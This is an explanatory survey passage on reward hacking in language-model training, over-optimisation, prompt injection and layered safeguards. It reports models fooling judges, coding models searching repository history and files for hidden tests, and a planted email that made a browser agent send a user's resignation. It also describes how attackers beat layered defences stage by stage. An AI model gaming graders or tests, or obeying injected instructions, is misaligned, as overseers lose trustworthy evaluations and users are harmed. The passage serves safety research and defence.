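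Training exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest product. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs. One judge almost never accepted any of the tricks, and training never exploited it. The researchers had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training data because the original model produced them in only 19 of about 175,000 answers. Without planting, no trick took hold within 300 training steps.

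Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem. When the problem is hard, an answer that fools the judge may be the only one to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. This is worrying because hard tasks are often the ones people most need help checking.

Models can also carry shortcuts from one setting to another. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models hard problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to look for them, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix or the computer's files for hidden tests. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments where such searches had worked.

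### Over-optimisation

In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured the general effect of optimising a model against an imperfect grader. They used one reward model, a network that scores answers, as a stand-in for people's true preferences, and trained other reward models on its choices to serve as graders. They tracked how far optimisation moved the model from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. True reward at first rose with the square root of this distance, then levelled off or fell, even as the grader's score kept rising.

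Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data for the grader. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and people have compared *M* pairs of answers. If a share *p* of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ·√(2·min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

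The comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant. The data don't distinguish the rest from average. The second limit follows because the best of *n* draws from a bell curve is typically at most about σ√(2 ln *n*) above the mean.

With 300,000 comparisons and *p* at 1%, the second limit is 4.2σ, and it applies once *K* passes 8.7. Optimising beyond that point can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the grader's errors. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.7σ, and doubling it from 4.2σ would take about 6.5 × 10^16 comparisons in total. In experiments that used a large reward model in place of people, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

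Better graders do help. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems, with larger models as judges. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, against three judges from one family:

| Judge's size (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted, before and after training | Answers that were correct, before and after training |
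|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

The largest judge limited the damage but didn't make the model any better at maths. The judge accepted one answer from a slightly larger model that was correct until the last line, where it gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

The damage can be large in professional work too. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's training score rose while its accuracy on unseen questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers grew longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

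A decline isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the top one does no harm. The harm depends on whether the grader's errors favour the answers that optimisation finds.

Developers can also retrain the grader as the model changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. It also reports that quality declines even under methods that learn from human preferences without a separate grader.

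### Limiting what any one failure can do

Researchers disagree about whether alignment should assume that AI systems will remain exploitable. Gleave and McLean (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, recommend planning for this. They worry less about outsiders tricking an AI system than about a powerful system exploiting the weaker systems developers use to train and check it. A system that grades the main system during training is at high risk because the main system earns reward by exploiting its errors. A tool used only for a final check is safer. But developers are unlikely to scrap an expensive system after one failed check, and if they adjust its training and test it again, it gets another chance to pass by fooling the tool.

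They gave a 20% chance that someone would solve robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that it would happen afterwards, and 35% that it would never happen. By "solved" they mean that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so the definition allows for smaller losses.

Their preferred response borrows the computer security principle of giving each program only the access it needs. For example, the main system shouldn't be able to query the tools that check it, and developers shouldn't train it on the results of those checks. This leaves fewer components that must be trustworthy.

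Official advice on prompt injection follows similar reasoning. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop SQL injection by having the database treat whatever the user types as data, never as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it processes both instructions and data as a sequence of tokens. If a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, a model screening CVs might obey it.

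David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely and should limit the harm it can do. A model that reads emails from strangers, for instance, should have no more privileges than those strangers. If the remaining risk is too great, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks later, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved and likened the problem to online scams. The company had trained an automated attacker against its own browser agent. In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

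Language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and information, so their design doesn't guarantee safety. But this doesn't show that attacks will stay easy, since people also receive both in the same language and usually tell them apart. The claim that attackers will always find a way in is true only if blind spots are unavoidable in all four senses, including recurrence. The case for limiting a system's access rests on a weaker assumption. If developers can't rule out a failure that someone could easily find and exploit while the system is in use, they have reason to limit the damage now, even if a permanent repair arrives later.

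Limits on access also make systems less useful. An assistant that loses the ability to send messages whenever it reads a stranger's email can't reply to that email. And developers can't fully isolate a grader from the model it trains, because the model learns something about the grader from every score. Gleave and McLean suggest reducing the pressure on the grader, for example by starting with a model that imitates people and limiting how far training moves it. This keeps *K* small in the formula above, which also limits the possible gain.

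### Making attacks too expensive

On a more optimistic view, robustness is an engineering problem that enough investment can solve for practical purposes. The main precedent is cryptography. As Gleave and McLean recount, codebreakers defeated most ciphers for centuries and broke the 1975 Data Encryption Standard in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, was still secure in practice when they wrote. They expect robustness research to get far more money once much of the economy depends on AI, and AI may do some of the research.

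OpenAI makes a related argument about prompt injection, though it doesn't expect a complete solution. It can inspect its models' weights and private reasoning, knows its own defences and has a great deal of computing power, so it can hope to find attacks before outsiders do, train against them and keep making new ones harder to carry out. The best-protected models have become harder to jailbreak, which supports this view, as does Wang's finding that larger judges are harder to fool.

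The success of ciphers and database security gives only limited support to the idea that AI systems can be secured against attackers. A cipher has a narrow, exactly specified task and a secret key that the attacker lacks. A grader of essays or research plans has no such key, and nobody can write down exactly what a good plan is. Attacks on databases became rare mainly because developers could separate commands from data, which they cannot do in language models. Repeated training against attacks also failed to secure Go programs, although Go has exact rules.

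OpenAI's advantage over outsiders also doesn't help against its own training process, which can have just as much computing power. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models turn out better when the judges used to train them reason before giving a verdict. But with enough training, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to produce answers that fooled much stronger judges, including one with about 120 billion.

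Investing in robustness can succeed even if every system has blind spots and repairs keep exposing new ones. Human attackers can be stopped by making failures take more money or effort to exploit than they are worth, so this position only has to deny that failures are easy to exploit. Training continues whether or not an exploit is worth the effort, so the grader's failures must be too rare or too well hidden for the whole training run to find. If one answer in a trillion fools the grader and training samples 100 million answers at random, the chance of finding one is about 1 in 10,000. The real chance could be higher because training isn't a random search, and a trick that partly works can lead to one that works better.

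### Doing without a robust grader

Some alignment researchers think it is a mistake to search for a grader that can withstand optimisation. In their view, the problem comes from building an AI system whose goal is to get high evaluations. A nurse who wants high satisfaction scores has a reason to look for ways to inflate them, but a nurse who cares about patients has no reason to look for ways to fool themselves about how patients are doing. Doing so would make their care worse.

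On this account, values are a large collection of tendencies that influence decisions in different situations. They needn't be perfect, because someone who lacks a few of the tendencies that make up kindness can still be kind. An AI system that can reflect on its own thinking would also avoid thoughts likely to mislead it, as a recovering gambler might avoid casinos. It wouldn't be searching for mistakes, though it might still make some.

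Critics reply that this only moves the problem, because developers still have to instil the right values and will do so by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them. If they want a system to value diamonds but sometimes mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, the system may come to value the pictures. It would then pursue pictures competently, with no intention of fooling anyone. Critics also argue that a grader needn't be perfect either, so long as the system can't find and exploit its remaining errors.

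Another objection is that people already have values of this kind and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. An AI system would have more chances to do the same if it considered far more ideas than any person does. Defenders of the proposal answer that other people deliberately design many of the ideas that trap us. But that answer offers little reassurance if the system has to deal with strangers who want to mislead it.

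The experiments on judges are relevant to this dispute because training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so it can exploit a grader even if the model isn't aiming for a high score. A system with good values might never attack its grader, but the training that formed those values might already have exploited it. Someone who holds this position can therefore accept that blind spots exist and recur, and even that a determined attacker could find them with little effort. But they still have to assume that training won't find a serious flaw in the grader while the system's values are forming. That is a lower standard than withstanding unlimited search, but nobody knows how much lower.

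### Defence in depth and correlated failures

All three approaches can use several safeguards at once, so that one may catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that very high safety usually requires this, because no single technique is reliable enough. The safeguards help less if they tend to fail together.

Suppose three layers of defense each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same attack with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If all their misses come from one shared blind spot, they miss the same 1%, and the second and third layers add nothing. If only a tenth of each layer's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, about one attack in 1,000 gets through, which is still about a thousand times as many as if all the failures were independent.

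For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. At miss rates of 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 920.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Using another company's model as a second check may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

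Software shows the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The paper also cites research that found models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, a panel of strong AI judges could be less diverse than a panel of weak ones.

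Combining different kinds of safeguard seems to work better than combining similar ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied checks that decide whether an AI agent may take a proposed action. Pairs of AI judges missed the same dangerous actions far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When a judge was paired with a list of fixed rules, their errors were close to independent. But nobody in the study was adapting attacks to these checks, and someone who has seen the rules could word a dangerous action to avoid them all.

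Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks against seven safeguards around a language model. Estimates based on testing the safeguards separately overstated how well the whole set would work. Much of the correlation between the safeguards' failures arose because some harmful requests were easier to get past any defence. Which safeguards worked also depended on the type of attack. The only safeguard that stopped nearly all of the first type let through 19% of the second.

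Even if layers of defense fail independently, a persistent attacker can get through. If each random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can tell which layer rejected an attempt may need far fewer. If each of three layers misses 1% of attempts, and the attacker can get past one without undoing progress against the others, beating all three takes about 300 attempts on average, or 100 per layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 study in which McKenzie and colleagues defeated a set of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

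Developers can make attacks harder by not revealing which layer of defence rejected a request. They can also add layers that don't depend on recognising an attack, such as a daily limit on how much money an agent can spend.
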